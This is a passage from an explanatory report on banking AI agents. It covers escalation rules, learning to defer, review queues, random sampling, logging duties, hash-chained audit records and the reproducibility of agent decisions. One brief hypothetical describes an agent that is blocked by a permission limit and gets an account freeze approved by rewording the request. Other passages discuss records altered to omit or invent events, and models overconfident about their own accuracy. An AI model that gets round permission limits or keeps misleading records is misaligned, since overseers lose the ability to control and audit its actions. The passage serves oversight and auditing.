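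## Which cases to send to a person

Dunning's bank can't have a person investigate all of its 1,079 daily alerts, so it has to decide which cases the agent settles alone and which go to a reviewer. Sharma's fraud agent never asked for help in 60 cases, although it got 21 of them wrong, so the bank can't simply rely on the agent to ask when it is unsure. The bank needs its own rule and a better estimate of where the agent is likely to be wrong.

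### The escalation rule

The rule for placing review points also works for choosing single cases. Reviewing a case is worthwhile if:

*q* × *c* × *L* > *r*

Here *q* is the chance that the agent is wrong, *c* is the catch rate, *L* is the loss from the error and *r* is the cost of the review, including the cost of waiting.

Suppose an error costs $2,000, reviewers catch 60% of errors, and a review costs $30, half of it for the reviewer's time and half for the delay. The bank should review the case if *q* is above 30 ÷ (0.6 × 2,000), or 2.5%. The threshold changes a great deal with the amount at stake:

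| Loss from an error | Review if the chance of an error is above |
|---|---|
| $60 (a small payment to a fraudster) | 83% |
| $300 (a wrongful freeze) | 17% |
| $2,000 | 2.5% |
| $6,400 (Dunning's payment, if it is fraud) | 0.8% |

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive a similar rule in *Act or Escalate?* but assume the person is always right. With a catch rate of 100%, the $2,000 threshold would be 1.5%. A bank that overestimates its reviewers will therefore send them cases that aren't worth their time.

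Reviewers also override correct recommendations. If they spoil a share *w* of the correct cases they see, at a cost of *K* each, the rule becomes:

*q* × *c* × *L* > *r* + (1 − *q*) × *w* × *K*

If reviewers spoil 1% of correct cases (*w* = 1%) and *K* = $500, the condition becomes 1,200*q* > 30 + 5(1 − *q*), and the threshold rises from 2.5% to about 2.9%. If they spoil 3%, it rises to 3.7%.

Sending every case to a person can make some results worse. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) simulates security analysts who judge 90% of real attacks correctly. When they reviewed alerts equal to 12% of the total, the system detected 97.1% of attacks but raised false alarms on 12.6% of harmless events. When they reviewed every alert, the false alarm rate fell to 0.7%, but detection also fell, to 88.5%, because the analysts dismissed some real attacks.

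The rule works well only if the bank chooses a good value for *L*. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which applies a similar rule to content moderation, estimates the cost of an error from the business lost when customers leave. A bank that did this would count Dunning's missed mortgage payment only if she changed banks because of it.

An agent can also escalate partway through a case. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a threshold for when a junior agent should hand its task to a more reliable senior one, taking into account the cost of the steps the junior would save by stopping. In a loan assessment, those steps might cost a few cents each, which is little compared with a $2,000 error. The greater benefit of escalating early is that the reviewer gets the case before the agent has acted on a mistake.

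### Estimating the chance of an error

An average error rate isn't enough to choose which cases to review. Suppose the agent makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases. That 2% error rate is below the threshold, and reviewing every case would cost $30,000 to prevent $24,000 of losses. But if some signal identifies 100 cases that contain 15 of the errors, reviewing only those would cost $3,000 and prevent $18,000 of losses.

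A **score band** is the simplest such signal. The bank sets two thresholds on the classifier's score, sends cases between them to a person, and settles the rest automatically. A person would then review Ortega's case, because its default score of 0.07 is close to the limit of 0.08. But the band would miss an applicant who scored 0.02 only because the agent misread a bank statement.

A middling score also does not always mean real doubt. In Sharma's test data, 103,165 payments scored between 0.2 and 0.8, but only 184 of them, about one in 560, were fraudulent. One likely reason is that training weighted each fraud several hundred times more heavily than a legitimate payment, which pushes scores up. At 20 minutes per case, reviewing every payment in this range would take more than 34,000 hours.

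**Calibrated confidence** estimates *q* more directly. An agent is well calibrated if it is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. A bank can correct a poorly calibrated agent using reviewed cases. If the agent was wrong in 32 of 400 cases where it reported 95% confidence, the bank should set *q* at 8% for such cases instead of 5%. The bank has to repeat this correction whenever it replaces the underlying model.

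DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight language models use their confidence to choose between acting on a prediction and escalating the case. The models predicted recorded human decisions, including whether a lender had approved a loan. When told how accurate such predictions usually were, GPT-5-nano escalated about half of its cases at 91% accuracy, while GPT-5-mini escalated that share only when accuracy fell to about 53%. A bank that switched between these two models could unintentionally change how many cases reach its reviewers.

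The researchers also inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated without that information. Models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and test condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with a self-estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its self-estimate was up to 38 percentage points too low on loans and up to 27 too high on Wikipedia comments.

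Telling the small model Qwen3.5-9B that an error was four times as bad as escalating barely changed its behavior, but combining this with extended reasoning raised its share of correct escalation decisions from 62% to 79%. Training it on worked calculations of this trade-off raised the share to 100%, even on a kind of task not included in the training. Without the information about accuracy, however, the trained model generated its own accuracy figures and the share fell to about 84%. It had learned the arithmetic, but a bank would still have to supply *q*. The experiment also counted a loan prediction as correct if it matched the lender's decision, which may itself have been wrong.

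Another approach is to train the agent's confidence on final outcomes. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) did this with an agent in a simulated household, and cut the average gap between its confidence and its success rate from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could predict from its first step which tasks it would fail, but was worse at distinguishing good and bad attempts at the same task. A lending agent with this limitation might learn that self-employed applicants' cases are difficult but fail to detect that it has misread Ortega's deposit. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead trains a separate model to judge the whole run, using signs such as uncertainty in the early steps and changes in the agent's confidence.

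A bank can also run the agent several times on a case and see how often it gives the same answer, although agents often repeat their mistakes. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models answer each question 20 times. Agreement was a useful guide to whether an answer was right on mathematics problems but not on medical exam questions, where one model was right only 79% of the time when all 20 answers agreed.

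Checking for **disagreement between the agent and the classifier** gives the bank a second opinion at almost no cost. In Sharma's test, disagreement was a good sign of an error, but the agent was also wrong in 29% of the cases where the two agreed. Sharma chose difficult cases, so a bank should see fewer errors, but agreement alone doesn't make a case safe to settle. In Ortega's case, the agent and the classifier would use the same income figure, so they could easily agree on a wrong result. A better check would be ordinary software that works out his income from the tax return alone.

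### Learning to defer

All of these signals estimate when the agent is wrong, but a person may be even worse at the same cases. Learning to defer takes this into account by training a model to choose between itself and a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced it in *Predict Responsibly*. For each case, their system tries to minimize:

loss = (1 − *s*) × (model's loss) + *s* × (person's loss)

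Here *s* is 1 if the model passes the case on and 0 if it decides the case itself. The older method, rejection learning, replaces the person's loss with a constant, so it treats the person as equally reliable on every case.

Suppose a model is wrong about 15% of self-employed applicants and 5% of salaried ones, while a loan officer is wrong about 25% of the self-employed and 2% of the salaried. Rejection learning would send the officer the self-employed applicants, because the model's predictions for them are less certain, whereas learning to defer would send the salaried ones, because the officer is more accurate than the model only on those. Madras and colleagues tested their method with simulated decision-makers, some biased or inconsistent, and found that it could make the combined system more accurate and fairer.

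Training a system to route cases is difficult because the number of errors is hard to minimize directly. Training therefore minimizes a smoother substitute, and a poor substitute can lead to the wrong routing rule even with unlimited data. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) provided a substitute that leads to the best rule as the data grow. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reviews and extends later work on teams of experts.

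These methods did not fit a fraud department well. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the methods would send every case to one person if that person were the best at everything. Many of them also need every expert's decision on every training case, while a bank normally pays only one analyst to look at each alert.

### Fraud teams with limited time

Researchers at Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software, built a public dataset to study these problems, described in *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023). It contains a million synthetic bank account applications, modeled on real ones, and the decisions of 50 simulated fraud analysts. Some analysts rely heavily on the classifier's score, some use only a few facts, and some are biased against older applicants. Each analyst can handle a limited number of cases per batch, and in some scenarios half of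 the analysts are absent.

The researchers compared three ways of assigning cases in 300 scenarios. The simplest declined the 5% of applications with the highest scores, assigned the next highest to analysts at random until the analysts' time ran out, and accepted the rest. The other two used a learned model of each analyst's errors to decide which analyst got each case. In teams with all types of analyst, the simplest method did best, with a weighted error cost of 746 to 768, compared with 765 to 790 for the learned methods and 918 for the classifier alone. The data may have contained too few frauds for the models to learn which analysts were good at catching them. The better of the two learned methods did best when a team's analysts all belonged to the same one of the three more predictable types.

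*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents an improved method called DeCCaF. One model estimates the chance of fraud, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge a case correctly. A solver then assigns the whole batch of cases at once, within each analyst's workload limits, so that the best analyst's time goes where it helps most. The method needs only one analyst's decision per training case.

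The researchers tested it on fraud alerts with nine simulated analysts and a classifier. In one typical scenario, a missed fraud counted as 1 and a wrongly rejected application as 0.057:

| Who decides on the alerts | Error cost per 100 alerts |
|---|---|
| Nobody: the bank rejects every application | 4.79 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 |
| Classifier and analysts, assigned at random | 4.0 |
| Classifier and analysts, by an earlier learning-to-defer method | 3.63 |
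| Classifier and analysts, by DeCCaF | 3.4 |

Across six scenarios, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. It was clearly better than the earlier method in five of them, but in the sixth it did no better than random assignment.

The main weakness is that the analysts are simulated. A formula produces their mistakes from the facts of the application, and none of them can phone a customer. The cost weights also treat a missed fraud as about 18 times as bad as a wrongful rejection. In the scenario above, the analysts wrongly rejected 25 of every 100 applications they reviewed, which looks acceptable only with those weights.

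A bank would also need a lot of data. DeCCaF learned from about 2,900 decisions per analyst, or about eight months' work at 18 cases a day, and the bank must know the right answer in each case. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) presents a method that needs less data because it requires no training of its own. On images of skin lesions, it used 10.5% of the expert labels that the strongest competing method needed, and it beat all the trained methods with two of the three image classifiers tested.

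Recent successors also drop the assumption that a reviewer is equally reliable all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang and Rosewarne, 2026) presents FALCON, which includes a curve for how accuracy falls as a person's workload builds up. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) uses each person's recent results to predict how reliable they will be next. Both ideas would suit a fraud team, but the second needs prompt feedback on whether decisions were right, and a bank often finds out too late, for example when a customer complains months afterwards.

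### When 200 cases arrive and there is time for 144

Suppose Dunning's bank has eight reviewers who each spend six hours a day on cases, and each case takes 20 minutes. They can review 8 × 6 × 3 = 144 cases a day. If the escalation rule sends them 200, most of the bank's options for handling the other 56 are bad.

If the cases are left to wait, the backlog grows by 56 a day and reaches 280 after a five-day week, which is almost two full days of work. A customer whose account is frozen must then wait longer to use it.

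If the reviewers have to finish all 200 cases, they get 14.4 minutes for each. If all the cases are equally likely to be wrong, this catches more errors than carefully reviewing 144 of them only if the catch rate, which is 60% for careful reviews, stays above 43%.

It can hire. Each reviewer handles 18 cases, so the bank would need four more.

The bank can instead raise the threshold until only 144 cases remain. Suppose the threshold for *q* rises from 2.5% to 4%, and the 56 dropped cases have an average *q* of 3.2%. Reviewing them would have prevented about $2,150 of losses a day and cost $1,680, so the bank gives up only about $470 a day. But this depends on *q* ranking the cases well. If *q* is little better than a guess, errors are about as common among the dropped cases as among the reviewed ones.

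Even an average of 144 cases a day is too many, because a busy day creates a backlog that the team has no spare time to clear.

Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026) study the problem in *PixSim*, a simulation of Brazil's instant payment system. A bank there can hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and the simulated payment goes through if no analyst has decided by then. The normal team had six analysts, who were busy about 80% of the time. The researchers compared two rules for escalating payments to analysts. One was fixed and also blocked the highest-scoring payments without review, while the other escalated fewer payments as the queue grew.

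| | Fixed rule | Queue-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that expired unreviewed, three analysts | 77% | 12% |
| Stolen value lost, six analysts | 12% | 22% |
| Stolen value lost, three analysts | 32% | 31% |

With a full team, the fixed rule lost less money. With half the team, this advantage disappeared and most of the rule's alerts got no review. Scheduling mattered as much as the rule. When the full team's hours were spread evenly over the day, 52% of the fixed rule's alerts expired, compared with 2% when the hours matched the flow of payments. The analysts' speed and accuracy are assumptions, so the exact figures won't carry over to a real bank.

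Saketos and colleagues mathematically derive the best rule for a queue, building on work such as *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024). The rule increases *r* by the delay that each new case causes for later ones, so the bank escalates less as the queue gets longer. Two customers with identical cases can therefore get different treatment because one arrived on a busy afternoon. To prevent this for the riskiest cases, a bank should always review those above a set level of risk and keep enough staff to do so.

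### What the bank doesn't learn, and random sampling

A bank learns whether its agent was right mainly from the cases people review, so mistakes in its routing rule can go unnoticed. Suppose the agent is wrong in 10% of cases that involve an insurance payout. The first ten reviews would have a 35% chance of finding no errors. If the bank then concludes that these cases are safe and stops escalating them, it won't get the evidence it needs to correct that conclusion. Saketos and colleagues found that a system that relied on its early averages made this mistake. Their method uses the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the evidence, and keeps escalating until people have reviewed enough cases.

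A simpler remedy is to send people a random sample of the cases the agent settled alone. Dunning's bank could escalate 130 alerts a day and use the remaining 14 places for a sample of the other 949. If a sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 2.5%, the bank would need reviewers to check 120 cases and find no errors, assuming they caught every error. If they caught only 60% of errors, it would need 200 cases, which would take about three weeks.

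Sampling is much worse at finding rare errors. If one in 5,000 automatically closed alerts is a real fraud, a sample of 300 has a 94% chance of containing none. The bank can improve its chances by sampling 10% of large payments and 1% of small ones. To estimate the total number of errors, it then counts each error found among the large payments as 10 and each one among the small payments as 100.

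Reviewers who are sent only difficult cases may forget what an ordinary one looks like and become too suspicious. Alves and colleagues also warn in the DeCCaF study that a system could give its most skilled analyst the hardest cases, which would lower that person's measured performance. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, to compare them fairly and to provide new training data. A few ordinary cases a day won't make the rest of the work less tiring, though.

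For refused loans, sampling solves only part of the problem. A reviewer who reopens Ortega's refusal may find the misread deposit but can't find out whether he would have repaid. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general problem that the data for judging a new system come from the old system's decisions. To learn whether refused applicants would repay, a lender has to lend to some of them. It could approve a small random share of those who narrowly failed, perhaps for smaller amounts, but some would end up with debts they can't pay. Checking is easier for many blocked payments, because the fraud team can call the customer and ask whether the payment was genuine.

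Some groups of customers will also face review more often than others. If the agent makes more mistakes with self-employed applicants, a sound rule escalates more of them, and Ortega gets a more careful decision but waits longer for it. Whether this helps him depends on the reviewers. In FiFAR, the classifier working alone wrongly rejected applicants in one age group about three times as often as those in the other. When half of the cases could go to a team of analysts whom the researchers had made biased against older applicants, the ratio rose to about five.

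Random sampling can show whether a group's higher escalation rate reflects a higher error rate, but small groups need a larger share of the sample. If 5% of customers belong to a group, 14 sampled cases a day will include fewer than one from that group on average, and collecting 200 would take about 286 days of sampling. Sampling also doesn't shorten the group's wait.

Criminals can learn a fixed threshold by trying different amounts. If the bank releases payments under $500 without review, they will send $450. Reviewing a random sample of these smaller payments means none is certain to escape review, but it is a weak deterrent. If reviewers check 1% of them and recognize 60% of the fraud they check, they have only an 11% chance of catching any of 20 fraudulent $450 payments.

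The sample is more useful as a warning, because a rise in fraud just below $500 would show that criminals have found the limit. The bank can then lower the limit or vary it from day to day.

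## Keeping records from which a decision can be reconstructed

Anyone who reviews a case later, for a random check or after a customer complaint, depends on what the bank kept. Suppose Ortega disputes his refusal after a year. If the lender stored only "refused, debt payments 35.1% of income", a second reviewer can confirm the arithmetic but can't find out that the agent chose among three income figures. An execution record, which is the stored sequence of inputs, tool results, model outputs and human actions in one case, would show that choice. It is also the main evidence of what the first reviewer did.

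### Logging and retention duties

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must identify the people who verified a match. A lending agent's log could therefore arguably comply without recording what the loan officer did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI systems share the work. It proposes also logging the points of oversight, each transfer of authority and who made the final decision.

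Article 19, available on activeMind.legal's *Article 19* page, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. The European Banking Authority told the European Commission that the logging duties complement existing banking rules, according to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, the retention duties start in December 2027 for lending and don't cover an agent that only detects fraud.

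The words "under their control" matter when a lender rents its language model, because the supplier may hold some of the logs. Six months is also a short time to keep logs for a five-year loan.

Older rules require longer retention. In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender to keep an application and the recorded information used to evaluate it for 25 months after telling the applicant the outcome. For business credit, the period is generally 12 months. A US bank must keep a suspicious activity report and its supporting documents for five years after filing. EU money laundering law generally requires banks to keep customer and transaction records for five years after the relationship ends.

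All these rules predate AI agents. The information a lender "used" most naturally includes whatever the agent's tools returned, but it is less clear whether that information also includes the intermediate notes in which the agent compared three income figures and discarded two.

### What an execution record must hold

A log can mention every action and still be useless. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, give the example of a log that shows an agent queried a database but omits the query and the result. An execution record for Ortega's application would need the following:

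| Part of the record | In Ortega's case | What a later reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Data as the agent saw it | Tax returns, bank statements and that day's credit report | Whether the agent misread a document |
| Tool calls and results | Each search and its limits; the default score of 0.07 | Whether evidence was missing |
| Instructions and settings | The agent's prompt and the model's settings | Whether the lender had told the agent to ignore one-off deposits |
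| Versions | The language model, the classifier and the lending policy | Which model and rules applied that day |
| Handoffs between agents | The figure "$4,100 a month", passed from a document agent to an assessment agent | Where the other two figures dropped out |
| The reviewer's screen | The summary and links in front of the loan officer | Whether the officer could have seen the choice |
| The reviewer's actions | Documents opened, time on each, changes and reasons | Whether the officer did more than click "approve" |

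The lender has to store the credit report itself, because a link would later open a different report. It also has to store the screen as the officer saw it. If the summary on that screen showed only $4,100, the lender should fix the screen before blaming the officer.

The record should also include failed attempts. Suppose Dunning's agent tries to freeze her account, a permission limit blocks it, and the agent then gets the freeze approved by rewording the request. A log of only successful actions would show an ordinary approved freeze. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers also log the plans an agent rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions.

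*Brain API* (2026) tested how much a fuller record helps. An ordinary log of permitted and refused requests was enough to answer two of six questions an auditor might ask, while a record that included the rejected alternatives was enough to answer all six. The fuller record was also enough to rederive all ten decisions tested. But the system's developers chose the questions, and no auditors took part.

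Research prototypes seldom record this much. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed studies of agents that trade securities and checked which signals each one recorded. It lists five as necessary to reconstruct a decision: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, the link between an order and its purpose, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. No study recorded more than three. Reasoning text was among the most common signals and human intervention among the rarest. For judging oversight, records of human intervention would be more useful than reasoning text, which may omit the real reason for a decision. The survey covers published research on trading, so banks' own fraud and lending systems may keep more.

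### Checking a claim that a person approved every action

Suppose Dunning's bank states that a person approves every account freeze. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that nobody can check such a claim until the bank specifies which policy and version it refers to, which actions and period it covers, which records would settle it, who writes those records, and what rule decides whether the claim holds.

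A bank might claim that every freeze in March followed its policy, which requires a reviewer to approve the particular account and action beforehand. Its account system logs 900 freezes. A separate approval system, which the agent can't write to, holds matching approvals for 899. The only evidence of approval for the remaining freeze is an entry in the agent's own log that a user clicked "confirm". If the approval system's log is complete, this freeze disproves the claim. If the approval system lost an hour of data that day, the bank can't determine whether the claim is true. The records support the claim only if all 900 freezes have matching approvals and the bank can show that no freeze bypassed the account system.

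Even then, as Zhao points out, the records don't show what the approver understood. A reviewer who clicked through 900 freezes without reading them would produce perfect records. The bank still needs to plant errors to find out whether reviewers catch mistakes. Zhao's similar example, about emails, uses invented records and no running agent, so the method itself is untested.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

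A bank that expects a lawsuit has a reason to alter its records. A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible, usually with a hash chain. A hash is a short value that software calculates from a piece of data. Each entry's hash also depends on the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry changes every later hash.

In a toy version, the lender computes each fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the number in the new entry and keeping the last three digits. The chain starts from 0. Suppose the log contains three numbers from Ortega's case, and someone later lowers his recorded income to $3,900 to make the refusal look more clear-cut.

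| Entry | Original calculation | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income: 4,100 | 7 × 0 + 4,100 = 4,100 | 100 | 900 |
| Monthly debt payments: 1,441 | 7 × 100 + 1,441 = 2,141 | 141 | 741 |
| Loan requested: 18,000 | 7 × 141 + 18,000 = 18,987 | 987 | 187 |

An auditor who knows that the last fingerprint was 987 can see that something has changed. The toy example has only 1,000 possible fingerprints, so a forger could easily find another set of numbers whose last fingerprint is 987. Real hash functions have so many possible values that finding such a match is practically impossible.

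The auditor must get the original fingerprint, 987, from someone other than the lender. Otherwise the lender could change the income, recalculate the whole chain and present the new fingerprint, 187, as the original. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) therefore combines a local chain with regular copies of its fingerprints on a blockchain. A bank could also send a daily fingerprint to its external auditor. *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that common tools for tracing agents' actions rely on the operator's cooperation, so they suit debugging better than disputes.

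The chain adds very little processing time or storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. If each of the 1,079 daily alerts at Dunning's bank involved 50 events, the chain would add about 28 megabytes a day. But most of these entries hold only identifiers and fingerprints, so the bank must store the documents and tool results separately. The bank can use a fingerprint to detect that a bank statement has changed, but not to recover the statement.

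### True and false records look alike

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, including anything false. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* by adding a hash chain to a program that runs an agent, calls its tools and writes its record. The chain verified all 28 false records they made the program write, 14 of which left out a reply from the model and 14 of which contained an invented sentence.

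Records can also be incomplete without intent to deceive. When a model sent several tool calls at once, one widely used program rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. This or a similar fault affected 19 of the program's 28 runs in one set. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it.

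Careful reading doesn't solve the problem. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and asked people and language models whether anyone had altered them:

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human volunteers (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

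A second, independent log worked much better. It recorded all traffic between the program and the model, and every process the program started. Software then compared this log with the agent's record, looking for events missing from the agent's record and events that appeared only there. On new runs, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for invented or changed entries raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, the rules set in advance had wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, and further exceptions were needed to reduce this to one.

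The experiment used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, but a bank is well placed to copy the idea because its agents work through systems that keep their own logs. If the account system logged a 36-month search of Dunning's history and the agent's record shows only the 24-month one, an auditor should ask what happened to the roofing payment. The account system's log can't show how the agent weighed what it found.

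### Han's verifiability gap

A complete and honest record still leaves open whether the bank could run the decision again and get the same result by the same process. This is the question of reproducibility, and it is central to the "verifiability gap" that Han defines for each decision:

gap = max(0, verification required − verification available)

An agent's decisions need more verification as its authority grows, and the amount needed also depends on who is checking, by what standard and how long afterwards. A decision can be verified to the extent that it can be faithfully explained and reproduced. If a federal examiner asks about Ortega's refusal after six months and the lender can offer only a verdict and a plausible rationale, the lender falls far short of the verification needed, even if the refusal was right and fair.

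Han also measures the gap in bits of information. Suppose a later auditor knows only that the lender approved Ortega. The agent could have used an income of $4,900 or $4,200, since both pass the debt check. If the two are equally likely, one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, is enough to tell them apart. In general, the record must contain at least as much information as the outcome leaves uncertain about the process. Meeting this minimum isn't sufficient, because a lender could store gigabytes of irrelevant data and still not know which income the agent used.

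A bank can close the gap by keeping better evidence of the reasons for a decision, preserving what it needs to rerun the decision, or giving the agent less authority. Han's four studies focus on rerunning decisions because a bank depends most on its suppliers for this.

#### Study 1: new releases of a supplier's model

Han wrote 32 cases, eight each on credit, trading, money laundering and portfolio rebalancing, and ran each three times on four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The releases spanned 185 days, and the cases and instructions stayed the same. The second release's most common verdict matched the first's in all 32 cases. The third and fourth releases each matched the first in 29. Every change was toward caution, such as from "buy" to "hold". The cases with changed verdicts differed between the third and fourth releases, so a bank can't tell from the total which old decisions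 to recheck.

The newer verdicts may well have been better, but a bank that had replaced the first release could no longer rely on the current one to show what the first would have decided.

Suppliers can also withdraw settings that make a model's answers repeatable. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, and setting it to zero removes most of that randomness. Claude Opus 5 rejects requests that set the temperature. With its default settings, it still gave the usual verdict in 959 of 960 runs. In the other run, it referred a credit application that was a clear approval, because of a single delinquency. Repeating a case on the same release was far more reliable than repeating it on a later one.

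#### Study 2: one agent or ten

Han next used a single model, a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, and varied how many agents shared the work. At temperature zero, the one-agent and ten-agent designs each gave the same verdict every time they repeated a case, but they agreed with each other on only 16 of the 32 cases, so the choice of design could change who gets a loan.

Without a fixed temperature, consistency first fell and then partly recovered as the chains got longer. On average, 91% of a case's runs gave its most common verdict with one agent, 75% with five and 88% with 40. The recovery was misleading because the 40-agent design had largely stopped distinguishing between cases. For example, it escalated all eight money laundering cases, while the single agent had cleared some of them.

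#### Study 3: a refreshed credit model

The third study used no agents. Han trained a simple statistical credit model on 5,808 real home equity credit records, then again on 7,745 records that included the first set. Both versions used the same five facts about each borrower and the same cutoffs. On 1,937 other records, they scored 0.7901 and 0.7899 on a measure of overall accuracy where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

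Even so, 23 decisions (1.2%) changed. One applicant's risk score fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, just below the refusal cutoff of 0.55, so a refusal became a referral to a person. All 23 applicants' original scores were within about 0.016 of a cutoff. If the lender had kept only the new model, it would have explained a referral that never happened. With the old model, Han could recover the refusal and confirm that changing any of three stated reasons turned it into a referral.

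#### Study 4: consistent answers to real applications

The last study gave 32 of these real applications to small Llama models. The credit model from Study 3 had refused 12, referred 10 and approved 10.

| Model size and number of agents | Average share of runs with the usual verdict | Usual verdicts on the 32 applications |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 1 agent, temperature zero | 100% | 32 approved |
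| 3 billion, 2 agents | 66% | 3 approved, 22 referred, 7 refused |
| 3 billion, 10 agents | 62% | 13 referred, 19 refused |
| 3 billion, 50 agents | 74% | 2 referred, 30 refused |
| 8 billion, 1 agent | 89% | 31 approved, 1 referred |
| 8 billion, 50 agents | 83% | 30 referred, 2 refused |

The most reproducible system in the table approved everyone, so a bank that monitored only consistency would have given it a perfect score. A bank should also check how the verdicts are distributed and compare some of them with known correct answers.

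Han suggests that the 50-agent designs gave uniform verdicts because information was lost as each agent summarized the previous agent's output. This is plausible, but the single agents also gave nearly every applicant the same answer, so the models may have been too weak for the task. The longer chains also had more agents at each stage and more text, and Han acknowledges that the study can't separate these causes.

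### How far Han's results go

The strongest results are that a new model version can change old decisions and that a consistent system can be useless. Neither depends on the exact percentages, which come from small sets of cases and, in the studies of agent chains, mostly from small models. The 90.6% figure comes from three changed verdicts in 32 constructed cases, so it is a poor estimate of how many real loan decisions an update would change.

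Han uses a crude measure of whether the process stayed the same, treating two runs as equivalent if every stage contains the same numbers and mentions the same possible actions. This doesn't distinguish an income of $4,200 from a debt of $4,200, or "approve" from "do not approve". On the three-billion-parameter model, the process matched in 25% of cases with one agent and in none with five or more, but part of this drop comes from requiring every stage to match, since longer chains have more stages at which a mismatch can occur.

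*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) used a more exact comparison on newer models. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each worked three times through 100 synthetic cases, half of them transaction alerts and half data problems. On average, 94% to 95% of a case's runs reached the most common decision for that case. Only 67% to 69% called the same tools in the same order, and 45% to 52% also used the same inputs and got the same results.

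In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 escalated a data problem in all three runs. It searched for earlier fixes under slightly different names across the runs, finding nothing in the first and a summary of 50 similar cases in the other two. Dunning's agent could likewise recommend a freeze every time, whether or not it found the landscaper. Many of the differences between runs are probably harmless, since two searches can run in either order and the study also counted changes in wording.

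Agreement between runs doesn't show that their records are complete either. When Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call, or every tool call, from 48 records, the repeated runs still matched perfectly because the same calls were missing from each.

Other research suggests that exact repetition is more achievable. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites experiments in which regenerating a model's output with fixed settings produced more than 98% identical tokens (the word fragments that models write in), and 100% on fixed hardware. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) found that models with seven to eight billion parameters gave fully consistent answers on financial tasks at temperature zero. A bank that runs its own model can therefore get much closer to exact repetition than one that rents a model, though Study 4 shows that this doesn't justify choosing a model that can't do the job.

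The number of repetitions also affects the result. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), Khatchadourian calculates that an agent that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% will give the same answer in all of three runs 73% of the time, but in all of eight runs only 43% of the time. A supplier could therefore make its agent look more consistent by testing it fewer times.

### Whether a bank needs to rerun old decisions

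A good execution record is enough for a second reviewer to reconsider Ortega's refusal, even if the agent no longer exists. Lenders can't rerun a human loan officer's past decisions either, and they have managed without doing so.

Rerunning the agent matters when someone needs to know why it made a decision. If Ortega suspects that his neighborhood counted against him, the lender needs to rerun his application with a different address on the same release of the agent, because a later release might have lost the bias or acquired a new one. The lender can avoid some of this problem by running such tests before each release goes into use and keeping the results. Those tests won't cover every question a future applicant raises, but they are better evidence about the old agent than any explanation the new one writes.

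### What better records would cost

Han recommends keeping an evidence bundle for each decision, containing the model, its settings, the tool results, the handoffs and the policy thresholds. Tool results are the best place to start, because the bank already receives them and they show what information the agent had. They don't guarantee an exact rerun, because the agent may make a request that it didn't make the first time. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian therefore calls for a frozen copy of the whole test environment or a rule for handling unexpected requests.

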